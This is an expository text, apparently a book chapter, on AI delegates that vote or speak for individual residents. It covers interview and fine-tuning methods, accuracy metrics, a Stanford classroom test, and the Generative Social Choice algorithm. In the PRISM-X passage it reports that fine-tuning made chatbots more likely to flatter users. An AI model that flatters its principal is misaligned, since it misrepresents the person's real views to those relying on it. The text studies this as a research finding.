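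The design of a delegate's memory also affects how well it keeps up with changing preferences. In a *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) test of this, GPT-5.5 with a written memory scored 79.9% and gave outdated answers 25.7% of the time. A system that retrieved stored facts by topic scored 56.9% and gave outdated answers 51.4% of the time. A note that the resident opposes tall buildings will still match a proposal for flats by topic after she has changed her mind, so a memory needs to record when she said something and what has happened since.

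The third option, fine-tuning, takes more data and work at the start, and correcting a mistake may mean training the model again.

### Fine-tuning on choices from Brazil's 2022 election

The main example of fine-tuning for political choices is the Brazilian study described earlier, in which the best of six small models predicted about 77% of choices. Its 67 policies came from the programmes of Lula and Bolsonaro. Gudiño and colleagues compared the models with a "bundle rule", which assumes that people back whatever their own side proposes. They divided the comparisons by the person's politics and by whose policy the person had chosen. This gave 24 results across the six models, and the models beat the rule in 21. When left-wing participants chose one of Lula's policies, for example, every model was right at least 80% of the time, against 71% for the rule.

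The rule cannot predict a choice between two policies from the same programme. The models were right about these choices 65% to 77% of the time, so they had learned something beyond party loyalty. Some of what they learned may be which policies are popular. A tougher baseline would predict that everyone prefers whichever policy most other participants prefer. A similar baseline, which gave everyone the average answer, beat the language models in all four datasets that Ahn and colleagues examined.

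The models were also sensitive to the order of the options. Without fine-tuning, they always picked the first policy listed. Even after fine-tuning, swapping the order could change the prediction, and consistency was sometimes below 70%. A delegate with this fault might vote differently depending on the order in which the council listed the options on the ballot.

The models were more useful for estimating what the whole group wanted. Gudiño and colleagues scored each policy by its win rate:

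Wᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ / Σⱼ (wᵢⱼ + wⱼᵢ)

Here wᵢⱼ is the number of times people chose policy i over policy j, so Wᵢ is the share of its comparisons that policy i won. The team calculated win rates from a small sample of the 267 volunteers and measured how closely these matched the win rates for everyone, using R², which is 100% when one set predicts the other perfectly. A 5% sample is about 13 people making roughly 33 choices each, so each policy appears in only about 13 comparisons. R² for this sample was about 30%. The team then fine-tuned models on data from those people and added predicted choices for a fifth of the remaining volunteers, which raised R² to about 75%. With a 25% sample, adding predicted choices raised R² by 7 to 10 percentage points.

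This is a large improvement for anyone with a small sample, although the population here was the 267 volunteers, not Brazil as a whole. The result is weak evidence for delegates, because mistakes about individuals can cancel out in a total. If a model swapped the resident's vote with her neighbour's, the win rates would stay the same, but the model would misrepresent both people.

Gudiño and colleagues also found that a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo reproduced the group's preferences better than the same model given a summary of the programme of each person's favoured candidate. But the summary contained nothing about the person, so the comparison does not show whether fine-tuning would beat a prompt containing an interview with them.

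All six models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer work has made fine-tuning for individuals look less promising. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, brought back 530 people who had rated chatbot replies two years before. Each person talked to four versions of a chatbot without knowing which was which. They preferred the fine-tuned versions to one with a personal profile in its prompt, and the profile version also used 38 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes). But training on a person's own ratings was only slightly better than training on everyone's ratings together. Fine-tuning also made the chatbot more likely to flatter people, so a model trained this way may please the resident without representing her views accurately.

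Ahn and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier survey answers and compared its predictions before and after. After fine-tuning, the predictions varied between people almost as much as real answers do, but they matched views to the right people less often. The model captured 1.7% of the variation specific to individuals, down from 4.3%. In another dataset, models fine-tuned on 170 experiments did well on those experiments but about as badly as an ordinary model on 40 new ones. For now, text in a prompt seems the better default for a delegate, since the resident can check it and fine-tuning has shown little advantage in capturing individuals.

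### Five methods from a Stanford classroom

About thirty students at Stanford's business school tried the prompt approach in spring 2026. *Training AI to Govern for Us*, which their lecturer wrote with Piper Fleming and Madeleine Mayhew, describes the exercise. Before the class, the students voted yes or no on ten real shareholder proposals, without knowing that these votes would later serve as a test. In class, each student spent time teaching an agent how they would vote. The system saved their answers in a preferences file and copied the file word for word into the prompt of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic.

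The lecturer had expected students to give simple yes or no answers to a series of proposals. Several of them invented something better:

- One student noticed after about twenty questions that the agent kept returning to subjects she had already covered. She asked for ten quick questions that it expected her to find hard, and it turned to gun control and healthcare.
- Another answered a handful of questions and then told the agent to attack his answers, to see whether he could defend them. From time to time it summarised what it had learned, and he responded to the summaries.
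- A third gave only five answers, but each was long and set out a rule, the evidence he would trust and the exceptions. His rule on emissions also covered pollution and deforestation, but he told the agent to treat environmental and social investing separately.
- A fourth let the agent choose ten questions, then asked what it had assumed about him and how it would vote on everything else. It suggested that he wanted transparency more than restrictions, which he had never said but agreed with.
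- A fifth had Claude read the newsletters she followed and write a "constitution" of her values from them.

The fifth method takes the least effort, but people also read writers they disagree with, so their reading may not reflect their values. The fourth is probably the easiest to add to any other method, because it exposes a wrong assumption before the agent votes based on it.

### What ten votes can show

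On average, the agents matched their students' votes 62% of the time. The agents of the first two students listed matched all ten votes. According to the account, agents flipping coins would produce two perfect scores about once in 4,600 tries. The account suggests that hard questions and debate are a promising way to train such agents.

Coin flips are too easy a comparison, since the average agent was better than that. Suppose instead that every agent had a 62% chance of matching each vote. The chance that a given agent gets all ten is

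p = 0.62¹⁰ ≈ 0.0084

and the chance of two or more perfect scores among thirty agents is

1 − (1 − p)³⁰ − 30p(1 − p)²⁹ ≈ 0.026

or about 3%. (The figure of 1 in 4,600 fits 22 scored agents better than thirty, and with 22 the chance would be about 1.5%.) So the two perfect scores were probably not just luck among equally accurate agents.

But the agents could have differed for reasons unrelated to how the students taught them. Some people are easier to predict, perhaps because they hold a consistent ideology or agree with the model's defaults. If ten agents had an 80% chance of getting each vote right and the other twenty had a 53% chance, the average would still be 62%, and two or more perfect scores would occur about 30% of the time.

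The lecturer also picked out the two methods after seeing the scores. The students with the top-scoring agents would have done something that looked like an explanation whoever they were, and these two did nearly opposite things, one covering more subjects while the other argued about a few. The account gives no scores for the other three methods. A ten-vote test is also very imprecise for one agent, since an agent that is right 62% of the time will often score anywhere from four to eight. A proper test would assign students to methods at random, use many more proposals, and check whether the agents beat a simple guess that each student votes with the majority of the class.

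### Choosing the next question

Xu and colleagues' system uses a mathematical version of the first student's method, which was to ask about whatever the agent knows least. After each answer, it estimates how much each remaining question would help it predict a set of target answers, then asks the most useful one. A question that everyone answers the same way provides no information. Suppose the delegate estimates a 50% chance that the resident would support the flats, and it could ask, "Would you accept taller buildings near the station?" The two answers are equally likely, and a yes would raise that chance to 80% while a no would lower it to 20%. The question would then provide about 0.28 bits of information on average, where one bit would settle whether the resident supports the flats.

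The system stops when the best remaining question is worth less than a chosen fraction ε of what the best question was worth at the start:

max value now < ε × max value at the start

Xu and colleagues report that, on the World Values Survey, their method stopped after 6% of the questionnaire and kept 94% of the improvement gained from using all of a person's answers. A standard adaptive testing method kept at most 42%.

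Improvised follow-up questions have done less well. Deng and colleagues randomly assigned people to an AI interviewer that adapted to their answers or to a fixed list of questions. The adaptive interviews drew out about 950 words per person, against 610, and covered more themes. But the models built from them predicted people's ratings no better (74% accuracy in both cases). Su and colleagues gave 26 of their participants both kinds of follow-up question and found no real difference (40.2% against 39.4%).

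These results are compatible, because Xu and colleagues' system had learned from thousands of other respondents which answers predict which, and it was predicting answers to the same survey. An interviewer that follows up whatever sounds interesting lacks that knowledge, and may learn a lot about the resident that is irrelevant to planning. Su and colleagues suggest using short scenarios that resemble the decisions to come, with questions about what people have actually done. Nobody has shown that this works, and their own fixed questions, which partly followed this approach, did not help. But it is worth trying, because Deng and colleagues got an improvement from one similar advertisement. The council could show the resident a few old proposals and ask how she would have voted on each and why.

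Cost is no longer much of an obstacle. In Deng and colleagues' study, a half-hour AI interview cost about $33, including the participant's payment, while one with a professional interviewer cost about $163.

### What a yes or no leaves out

Suppose the resident and her neighbour both say yes to the flats and yes to a night bus. She would barely notice the flats but needs the bus to get home from work. He wants the flats for his daughter and never takes the bus. Their answers are identical, but she would give up the flats to save the bus, and he would do the opposite. In the mock legislature the Stanford class later held, one agent conceded the issue its student cared about most. The student suspected she had never taught it how strongly she felt.

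A yes can also hide indecision. Someone who leans slightly towards the flats gives the same answer as someone who has campaigned for them for years, and a delegate that treats the two alike will argue for the first person more confidently than that person would.

A few systems collect more than this. *GUIDE* (2026) asks people to choose between options, but it can also ask whether one consideration always outweighs another, or whether a preference holds only under some condition, like the Stanford student's exceptions on emissions. It picks the question that should be most informative before using a language model to word it, which keeps costs down. *Agora* (2026) prompts a model with an interview transcript to predict how much the person would agree with a new policy, from 0 to 100, and to rate its confidence in that prediction numerically. A delegate could use the confidence score to decide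 when to ask its principal, but the score doesn't measure how sure the principal is. She might be certain about something she never mentioned, or torn over something she discussed at length, so the interview also has to include questions about how sure she is.

### Interviews that change the answer

An interview can change the views it is meant to record. Even the wording of a question has some effect. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), changing only the instruction shifted people's stated preferences slightly towards the pattern the researchers wanted. A long conversation can probably have a larger effect. Participants in *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment via LLM-Based Interviews* (2026) reported understanding their own preferences better after an AI interview about their taste in images, which may also change how they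 answer.

The Stanford methods that seem most promising are also the most likely to have this effect. A person who defends an opinion against an agent's attacks may come to hold it more strongly or give it up. The fourth student recognised the principle of transparency as his own when the agent proposed it, but the agent may have helped him form that preference, which Fell noted can happen. The lecturer wrote that on some issues it felt more like "letting Claude do the thinking for us".

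This also complicates the scores, because the Stanford students voted before they taught their agents. If the teaching changed a student's mind, an agent that correctly voted for the new view would have counted as wrong. Su and colleagues interviewed participants before collecting their answers, and they note that the interview may have influenced those answers.

Showing people what the system has concluded about them is a partial safeguard. In an experiment in *From Weights to Words* (2026), a model wrote its main inferences about a participant in plain sentences, and the participant kept or deleted each one. This lets people remove obvious mistakes, but it does little for someone with no settled view. To measure how much the interview changes people's views, a designer could have one group vote on the same few proposals before and after it, and a second group vote twice without an interview.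 If the first group changed its votes more often than the second, the interview was the likely cause.

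## Testing a delegate against the person

The resident can test how well her delegate predicts her answers before a real vote. She answers some questions herself, withholds her answers from the delegate, and counts how often its answers match hers. Researchers have run this comparison with thousands of people and reached very different conclusions. Much of the disagreement comes from which questions they asked and what they compared the scores with.

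### Designing the test

The designer could collect 50 old planning proposals from other towns and have the resident vote yes or no on each. The delegate must not see her answers, or anything close to them. If her interview already covered flats on a car park, another question about them tests only whether the delegate can find the passage. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans and predicted their answers to a long survey. According to the paper's November 2026 revision, they screened all 54,694 pairings of a survey question with an interview question and removed 27 survey questions that were too similar.

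If a test comes from a published study, the model may also have been trained on it. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested simulated people on the default effect, the tendency to stay with the preselected option. The simulated people showed the effect strongly in a classic experiment but not in a newly designed one. Old proposals from small towns carry little of this risk, and proposals written after the model's training carry even less.

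With only fifty votes, a delegate that agrees with the resident on 85% of all proposals could easily score anywhere from 75% to 95%.

Some time later, she votes on the same proposals again without looking at her earlier answers, which shows how often she agrees with herself. The result depends on how long she waits. Park and colleagues waited two weeks. Of the 131 questions they could compare with an older study that re-interviewed people at two-year intervals, their participants were more consistent on 108. A longer wait gives people more time to really change their minds, which the designer of a delegate should want to know about. If the delegate will vote four months after the interview, a second round after four months shows how much of its error comes from old information.

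The designer then needs some simple rivals for the delegate to beat:

- random guessing
- the commonest answer among other residents
- her party's position
- the same model with only her age, education, party and similar details
- the same model with no information about her at all

If the delegate can't beat the last of these, the interview has contributed nothing.

The designer should score each delegate against the person it represents before adding up any votes, because errors about individuals can cancel out in a total, as they could in the Brazilian win rates. The designer should then break down both the individual and aggregate scores by group. People's second round of answers should also be broken down this way, because some groups repeat their own answers less often than others, and that inconsistency should not count as delegate error.

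### Normalised accuracy

Researchers often adjust a delegate's score for the person's own inconsistency:

normalised accuracy = (delegate's agreement with the person) ÷ (person's agreement with their own earlier answers)

Suppose the resident repeats 40 of her 50 votes in the second round, and her delegate matches 34 of her original votes. Its normalised accuracy is 0.68 ÷ 0.80 = 0.85. The adjustment is reasonable because the delegate shouldn't be expected to predict answers that she can't reproduce herself.

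But the ratio can make a delegate look much better than it is. Her neighbour has no strong views on planning and repeats only 30 of his 50 votes. His delegate matches 27 of the 50, so it scores 0.54 ÷ 0.60 = 0.90. That is higher than the resident's delegate scored, but only a little better than flipping a coin, which would match 25 votes and score 0.83.

A normalised accuracy of 1 doesn't mean that a delegate is perfect, because a delegate can score higher. If a person answers the same two-option question on two different days, with an 80% chance each day of giving the answer they lean towards, their answers agree when both follow the leaning or neither does. This happens 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. A delegate that always gives the answer they lean towards will match them 80% of the time, so its normalised accuracy is 0.80 / 0.68, or about 1.18.

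A more informative figure is how far the delegate gets from a simple rival towards the person's own consistency:

share of the gap closed = (delegate − rival) ÷ (person's own consistency − rival)

If the most common answer in town matches the resident's vote 60% of the time, her delegate has closed (0.68 − 0.60) ÷ (0.80 − 0.60) = 40% of the gap between that baseline and her own second answers. This figure is less flattering than 85% but closer to what she would want to know. It becomes unreliable when the baseline does almost as well as the person's own second answers, because the denominator is then close to zero.

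### Agents built from two-hour interviews

The best-known result in this field is a normalised accuracy of 85%, reported by Park and colleagues in 2024. They had an AI interviewer talk to each participant for about two hours about their life story and views on current issues, following a script that sociologists had written for another project. They then put the whole transcript in a language model's prompt and told the model to answer as that person. On 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, the agents matched 68.85% of people's answers. People matched 81.25% of their own answers when asked again two weeks later, and dividing the first percentage by the second gives about 85%.

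*Identity from the Outside* (2026) warns against reading the 85% as plain agreement, as readers often have. It also points out that the figure covers questionnaires and set tasks, and does not show that an agent could pass for someone in conversation, least of all with people who know them well. The 68.85% cannot be compared directly with the 77% from Brazil or the 62% from the Stanford class, because those tests offered two options, so guessing would be right 50% of the time, while guessing on this survey was right 27% of the time.

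Agents that knew only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology had a normalised accuracy of 71%, so the interview added about 14 points. Much of the interview was unnecessary, since agents still scored 79% when 80% of the transcript was removed at random. In games played for real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger, the interview made no significant difference to the size of the agents' errors.

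### Testing simulated people on new questions

Peng and colleagues set a harder test. More than 2,000 Americans had already answered over 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, economic preferences and background, which took about two and a half hours on average. The team put each person's answers in a GPT-4.1 prompt to make a digital twin. Of the same people, 1,784 then took part in 19 new studies on subjects such as politics, privacy, hiring and the news, and the team gave the twins the same questions. The team registered 164 measures in advance, so they could not select the favorable ones afterwards.

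Their accuracy score gives partial credit for close answers. It is 1 minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, divided by the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the score is 1 − 1/6 = 0.833. They also calculated the correlation between twins and people on each measure, which is high when people who give higher answers have twins who also give higher answers.

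| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic details | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The long profile barely improved accuracy. It raised the score by 0.014 over giving the model no information about the person, and its lead over 14 demographic details was too small to distinguish from chance. It improved correlation more, but the correlation was still low at 0.197, which means that the twins accounted for only about 4% of the variation between people.

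One score can change without the other. Suppose two people with similar backgrounds rate their sense of lacking control at 2 and 4. A model that knows only their backgrounds might answer 3 for both. With the long profiles, it might answer 3 and 5, which is the right order but still one point off for each person. Correctly ordered answers would help the council find out which residents were most worried about parking. They wouldn't help a delegate vote correctly if both answers fell on the wrong side of the cutoff between yes and no.

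Park and colleagues had reported much higher correlations in 2024, but they calculated them across questions for each person. A model can do well on that measure by knowing which answers are generally popular. Peng and colleagues compared people with each other one question at a time, so that knowledge doesn't help.

To find out whether the language model or the profile was at fault, Peng and colleagues trained a conventional statistical model on real answers to each new question, which the twins never had. Even with answers from 650 people and each person's full profile, the statistical model's correlation stayed below 0.29. The profiles contained little that was relevant to the new questions. Changing the language model also made little difference. GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro did no better overall than GPT-4.1, whose best setting reached 0.232. A summary a tenth as long as the full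 profile worked about as well as the full profile.

Correlations were lower on political questions and on questions where people might feel pressure to give a respectable answer. Much of what a council votes on falls into these two categories, so the results are worse for delegates than the average suggests.

### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues also looked for patterns in the twins' mistakes and found five, each of which a designer can check for in a delegate:

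- Too little individuality. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 measures. They were also closer to the answers of a model with no information about the person (an average distance of 0.175) than to the person's own (0.252). The check is to compare how widely delegates' answers and people's answers spread.
- Stereotyping. The twins were closer still to a model that knew only demographics (0.132). A designer can run that model beside the delegate and see which of the two the delegate follows when the person and the stereotype disagree.
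- Uneven accuracy. Twins tended to be more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, and moderate politics and religious habits. The check is to compare accuracy across groups.
- Ideological bias. Twins trusted other people more than their humans did, were more willing to pay tax for everyone's healthcare, and were more accepting of algorithms in hiring. Here the designer needs to see whether errors on different subjects point the same way.
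- Excessive rationality. Twins tended to answer factual questions perfectly when their humans did not, and they avoided some common errors of judgement. New questions with a correct answer will reveal this, provided the designer also records how often people get them wrong.

Excessive rationality can make a delegate act as a trustee when nobody chose that role for it. If the resident has misunderstood how the council will pay for the flats, a delegate in the mandate role should vote on her understanding, or ask her. A delegate that cannot set aside what it knows will instead vote as a better-informed version of her. Peng and colleagues suggest that twins may be more useful as well-informed advisers than as copies.

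### The same interviews with a current model

In their 2026 revision, Park and colleagues replace GPT-4o with Claude Opus 5.5 and test several of these distortions. The raw scores below come from that revision, and the other two columns are calculated from them.

| Prediction from | Raw agreement | Normalised | Share of gap closed above commonest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% | none |
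| Commonest answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

A rule that gives everybody the same answer has a normalised accuracy of 75%, so a score of 85% or 90% means little by itself. Still, the interviews clearly helped. A simulation given both the interviews and the survey answers closed two thirds of the gap between 75% and 100%, while one given demographics closed almost none of it.

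The richer simulations also passed two of the tests that Peng and colleagues' twins had failed. They agreed with the person more often than with either a model that had no information about the person or a demographic stereotype. Across eight measures of distortion, interviews and surveys together removed a median of 53.5% of the error. The variation in answers rose from 70% to 87% of the human level. The simulations still exaggerated how closely people's attitudes match their ideology, but less than before.

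The newer model may help explain why these results are so much better, but Peng and colleagues gained little from changing models. The likelier reason is that the information was closer to the questions. When the simulation predicted a person's answer to one survey question, it could use their answers to the others in the same survey, including those on related subjects. Interviews were better for predicting people's background, work and religion, while survey answers were better for predicting attitudes. For the resident's delegate, the equivalent of those survey answers would be her votes on earlier planning proposals. Park and colleagues say that collecting this much information would not be worthwhile if the interview covered one subject and the predictions another.

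Richer information did not make the simulations more accurate in the games with real money. Their errors ranged from 0.27 to 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, while always predicting the average choice gave an error of 0.28. A smaller model fine-tuned on participants' own answers reduced the error to 0.24, but it did so by predicting the same answer for nearly everyone. This is discouraging for delegates that have to bargain, because dividing money with a stranger is probably closer to bargaining than anything else in the study.

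Three of the researchers founded a company, Simile, that develops simulations of people, and a fourth owns shares in it. The team collected the data before the company existed but made the revisions afterwards. The raw interviews are not public, so outsiders cannot fully repeat the work. Peng and colleagues, by contrast, released their data and code.

### How accurate delegates can reverse a vote

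Suppose 1,000 people decide on the flats, and 520 would vote yes and 480 no. Each has a delegate that is right 85% of the time. If the errors are independent and equally likely on both sides, the expected number of yes votes is

520 × 0.85 + 480 × 0.15 = 442 + 72 = 514

The count will vary around 514 with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.85 × 0.15), or about 11 votes, so it will fall short of a majority about one time in ten.

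Now suppose the delegates make exactly 150 errors, which is still 85% accuracy, but 86 of the errors turn a yes into a no and only 64 do the reverse:

520 − 86 + 64 = 498

The delegates reject the flats by 502 votes to 498. They are wrong about 86 supporters and 64 opponents. Errors spread evenly over the two sides would have been 78 and 72, so a shift of eight errors was enough to reverse the result. The delegates are right about 83.5% of the supporters and 86.7% of the opponents, a three-point difference that few people would notice in a report on accuracy. In general, the result reverses when errors about the winning side outnumber errors about the losing side by more than half the true winning margin. Here the surplus is 22 and half the margin is 20.

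With a million people and the same 52% majority, independent errors would practically never change the result, but errors skewed in this way almost always would.

Accuracy gaps of three points between groups are common. In Park and colleagues' revised results, accuracy differed by 7.9 points between the best- and worst-predicted ideological groups when the model was given only demographics, and by 5.2 points when it was given interviews and surveys. The consistency of people's own answers also differed by 5.2 points across ideological groups, so the simulation based on interviews and surveys may not have added any unfairness. Using it could still reverse the result of a close vote that divided people along ideological lines.

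Whether the errors lean politically seems to depend on the system. DAPLab, a Columbia University research group that worked on the twins, describes a "blue-shift" in which richer descriptions of people produced more progressive answers. Park and colleagues found almost no lean on questions related to ideology. A town would therefore have to measure the lean of its own delegates on its own proposals.

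The results for totals are also mixed. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a system that produced good totals without interviews or records of individuals. On opinion surveys, about 6% of its predicted answers for a group would have to move to a different option to match the group's real answers. Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 did about as well as the system. On a separate set of questions, the system's error was 4.5%, compared with 5.6% for giving every group the national result.

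American results are less favourable. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that surveys of digital twins tested by the Pew Research Center estimated the public mood poorly, with particularly large errors for Republicans and Black adults. The twins also tended to exaggerate differences between groups and make some answers look nearly universal, according to a companion chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026).

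The polling firm Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in whether AI can replace them. In its *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, a system called THESEUS came within about two points of real polls on familiar questions, such as approval of President Trump, but missed by up to 12.8 points on newer ones. It pulled the answers of every party's supporters towards an even split. Raising the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 reduced the average error only from 6.8 points to 6.7, as one would expect if the simulated people shared the same mistakes. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* reports that synthetic polls had a typical error of 8.3 points on the margins of 14 races, compared with 6.4 for averages of ordinary polls.

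With errors of this size, a council should treat a narrow result among delegates as undecided and ask the residents themselves. A result of 600 to 400 is much safer. At 85% accuracy, the residents' own vote would reverse it only if at least 126 of the 150 errors favored the winning side.

### Choosing a score for the job

Published frameworks for evaluating digital twins don't always test how well a model represents an individual. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which runs large international discussions about AI, has built one from its survey data that tests predictions about groups. CIP's *The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework* describes giving a model a description of a group, such as young women in American cities, and the group's answers to several questions. The model then predicts what percentage of the group will choose each answer to a new question. The framework measures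 how accurate the predictions are, whether they improve with more information about the group, and whether they are equally good for different groups.

This is a sensible test for a government that wants to know how rural voters might react to a climate policy. But CIP also presents it as a way for people to judge whether an agent can represent them personally, and it is too weak for that. A model could correctly predict that 70% of young women in cities will agree with something without being able to predict which of them will.

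In *Testing LLMs as Discursive Agents in Deliberative Processes*, Veri models agents on the ways people argued in real citizens' assemblies and examines whether the agents reproduce those people's patterns of reasoning. The aim is to bring missing perspectives into a small assembly. Success would mean that the agents voiced a perspective well enough to be useful to the assembly, but it would not entitle any of them to vote on a particular person's behalf.

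Novelli makes a similar point about simulated focus groups. He told Karpas that language models imitate average behaviour well and outliers badly, and that outliers matter in politics because they can change other people's minds. His advice to weigh the risk of the decision applies to delegates too, and each use of one calls for its own evidence:

| Use | Score to look at | Score that can mislead |
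|---|---|---|
| Casting one person's vote | Agreement with that person's hidden votes, compared with the commonest answer | Accuracy of the town's total |
| Counting a town's votes | Surplus of errors in one direction, compared with the margin | Average accuracy |
| Finding the residents most affected | Correlation across people | Average distance from their answers |
| Drafting or commenting | Whether the person would sign, and what outcome the text leads to | Similarity of wording |
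| Bargaining | Whether the person would accept the trade | Agreement on separate yes-or-no questions |

A delegate may be suitable for one of these jobs and not for others. On the evidence so far, a general personality profile is more promising for finding the residents most affected than for casting their votes, and its use in bargaining has the least support.

### Why a model cannot do the judging

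Asking people is slow, so researchers often have a second model judge whether a delegate's answer suits its principal, as Jarrett and colleagues did. This can miss errors because the judge and the delegate are likely to make the same guesses.

Using a generic model as the judge can give the worse simulation a higher score, because this method rewards ordinary answers. In their revision, Park and colleagues compared simulations of 200 participants with a generic model that had no information about them. If that model were the judge, and an answer counted as correct whenever the model would have given the same one, the demographic simulation would score 75% and the simulation with interviews and surveys would score 64%. But the demographic simulation matched the real people's answers 61% of the time, while the richer one matched them 73% of the time.

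In most of the errors that Su and colleagues audited, nothing in the interview transcript favored the person's real choice. A model judge would normally read the transcript too, which ought to help, but in these cases it will approve the mistake if it makes the same assumptions as the delegate. It could still catch obvious faults, such as a delegate that contradicts its own notes. Before relying on it for anything more, a designer would need to check its verdicts against what people say.

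CIP proposes a "Volitional Turing Test", which an agent passes if its principal could not tell its choices from ones they would have made themselves. The resident should vote before she sees her delegate's vote. If she sees it first, she may find it reasonable even if she would have voted differently. Participants in the energy study similarly felt well represented by agents whose answers often differed from theirs.

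The test need not take much of a resident's time. If each of the 1,000 residents voted personally on five randomly chosen proposals out of the year's forty, the town would have 5,000 votes to compare with the delegates' votes. That should be roughly enough to detect a three-point difference in delegates' accuracy between people who say yes and people who say no. Five votes are too few to measure any single delegate's accuracy well, so a resident who wanted to know about her own would have to vote on more proposals.

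## An algorithm for drafting statements that represent a population in proportion

A delegate that predicts votes needs a proposal to vote on. Suppose the council instead asks an open question, such as what should happen to the car park. It has interviews with 1,000 residents and wants five short statements that together represent their views. If two fifths of the residents hold roughly the same view, two of the five statements should express it.

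*Generative Social Choice*, by Sara Fish, Paul Gölz and colleagues, presents an algorithm for drafting statements that represent a population in proportion, and proves that the algorithm leaves no large, united group without a statement. The proof assumes a language model that never makes mistakes.

### Why ordinary voting cannot choose a text

A voting rule needs a list of options and some information about what each voter thinks of each one. Nobody can supply either when the options are texts, because there are too many possible texts. A vocabulary of a million words allows 10³⁰⁰ sequences of fifty words. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but the sensible ones are still too numerous to list on a ballot.

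If someone draws up a shortlist of options, nothing they leave off can win. In the 2016 Brexit referendum, British voters could choose only between the status quo and leaving the European Union. Fish and colleagues point out that an intermediate option might have had much more support. Online platforms such as Polis get a longer list by having participants write statements and vote on each other's, but the result still has to be something that a participant happened to write.

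A language model can write statements that nobody has proposed and predict how people would rate them from what those people have already said. Social choice theorists prove guarantees about voting rules, but nobody can prove much about a language model. Fish and colleagues therefore first assume that a model answers certain requests, called queries, perfectly, and prove what an algorithm can guarantee with those answers. They then implement the queries with a real model and measure how good its answers are. The theorems will not go out of date as models change, because a better model comes closer to meeting the assumption. But the theorems alone guarantee nothing for a model whose answers are only nearly perfect.

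### The two queries

A discriminative query asks how one participant would rate one statement:

DISC(i, α) = uᵢ(α)

Here i is the participant, α is the statement, and uᵢ(α) is the rating i would give α. This is the same prediction task as in the previous section, with a rating in place of a yes or no.

A generative query asks for a new statement. It takes a group of participants S and a number r:

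GEN(S, r) = the statement α that makes the r-th highest rating within S as high as possible

The search covers every possible statement. To see how it works, suppose that there are only six residents and three statements worth considering. A calls for flats on the car park, B for keeping the car park, and C for a careful study of the options. The residents would rate them as follows, from 0 to 6:

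| Statement | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

With r = 1, the query returns A, because participant 1 rates it 6. With r = 3, it compares the third-highest ratings, which are 5 for A, 4 for B and 3 for C, and returns A again. With r = 6, it compares the lowest ratings and returns C. As r increases, the query shifts from statements that suit a few people very well to bland ones that nobody minds much.

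### Balanced justified representation

If n participants share k statements equally, each statement should speak for n/k people, so a group of that size deserves one. Fish and colleagues turn this idea into a requirement called balanced justified representation (BJR). A slate satisfies BJR if there is some way to match each participant i to one statement on it, written ω(i), so that every statement gets n/k participants (rounded up or down) and no group has a valid complaint. A group S has a valid complaint if all of the following hold for some statement α and some rating level θ:

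- |S| ≥ n/k, so the group is large enough to deserve a statement.
- uᵢ(α) ≥ θ for everyone in S, so there is a statement that they would all rate at θ or higher.
- uᵢ(ω(i)) < θ for everyone in S, so every one of them rates their own statement below θ.

The statement α can be any possible text, so a group can validly complain that a statement is missing even if nobody has written it.

In the example, a slate of two statements has to satisfy every group of three participants. A slate that contains C twice gives everyone a statement they rate at 3. It fails BJR because participants 1 to 3 all rate A at 5 or higher, so they have a valid complaint at θ = 5 that A was left out. Participants 4 to 6 have a valid complaint at θ = 4 that B was left out.

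The equal shares stop a small group from taking up too much of the slate. Suppose two residents want flats, a third wants parking, and the slate has one statement for flats and two for parking. Everyone can find a statement they like, but under BJR each statement can represent only one resident, so one supporter of flats is left with a parking statement. Since n/k is 1, that resident alone is enough for a valid complaint.

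### Process 1, line by line

The algorithm, which Fish and colleagues call Process 1, builds the slate one statement at a time:

1. Put all n participants in a set S, and start with an empty slate.
2. Run GEN(S, n/k) to get the statement whose (n/k)-th highest rating within S is as high as possible.
3. Add that statement to the slate.
4. Run DISC for everyone in S, and pick out the n/k people who would rate the new statement highest.
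5. Remove those people from S, because they now have their statement.
6. Return to line 2 until the slate has k statements.

If n/k is not a whole number, the query in line 2 rounds it up, and the first few groups have one more person than the rest.

For the six residents, n/k is 3. In the first round, the third-highest rating is 5 for A, 4 for B and 3 for C, so the process picks A and removes participants 1, 2 and 3. With only participants 4, 5 and 6 left, the third-highest rating is the lowest, which is 0 for A, 4 for B and 3 for C. The process picks B and returns the slate of A and B. Every participant rates at least one of these statements 4 or higher, and no other statement could get a 5 from three participants.

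To prove that this always works, suppose a group of at least n/k people would all rate some statement α at θ or higher. The process eventually removes everyone, so consider the first round in which it removes a member of this group. The whole group was still in S at the start of that round, so the generative query could have returned α. The statement it did return must therefore also have at least n/k ratings of θ or higher from people in S. The process removes the people who rate that statement highest, so the removed member rates it at θ or higher, and the group has no valid complaint.

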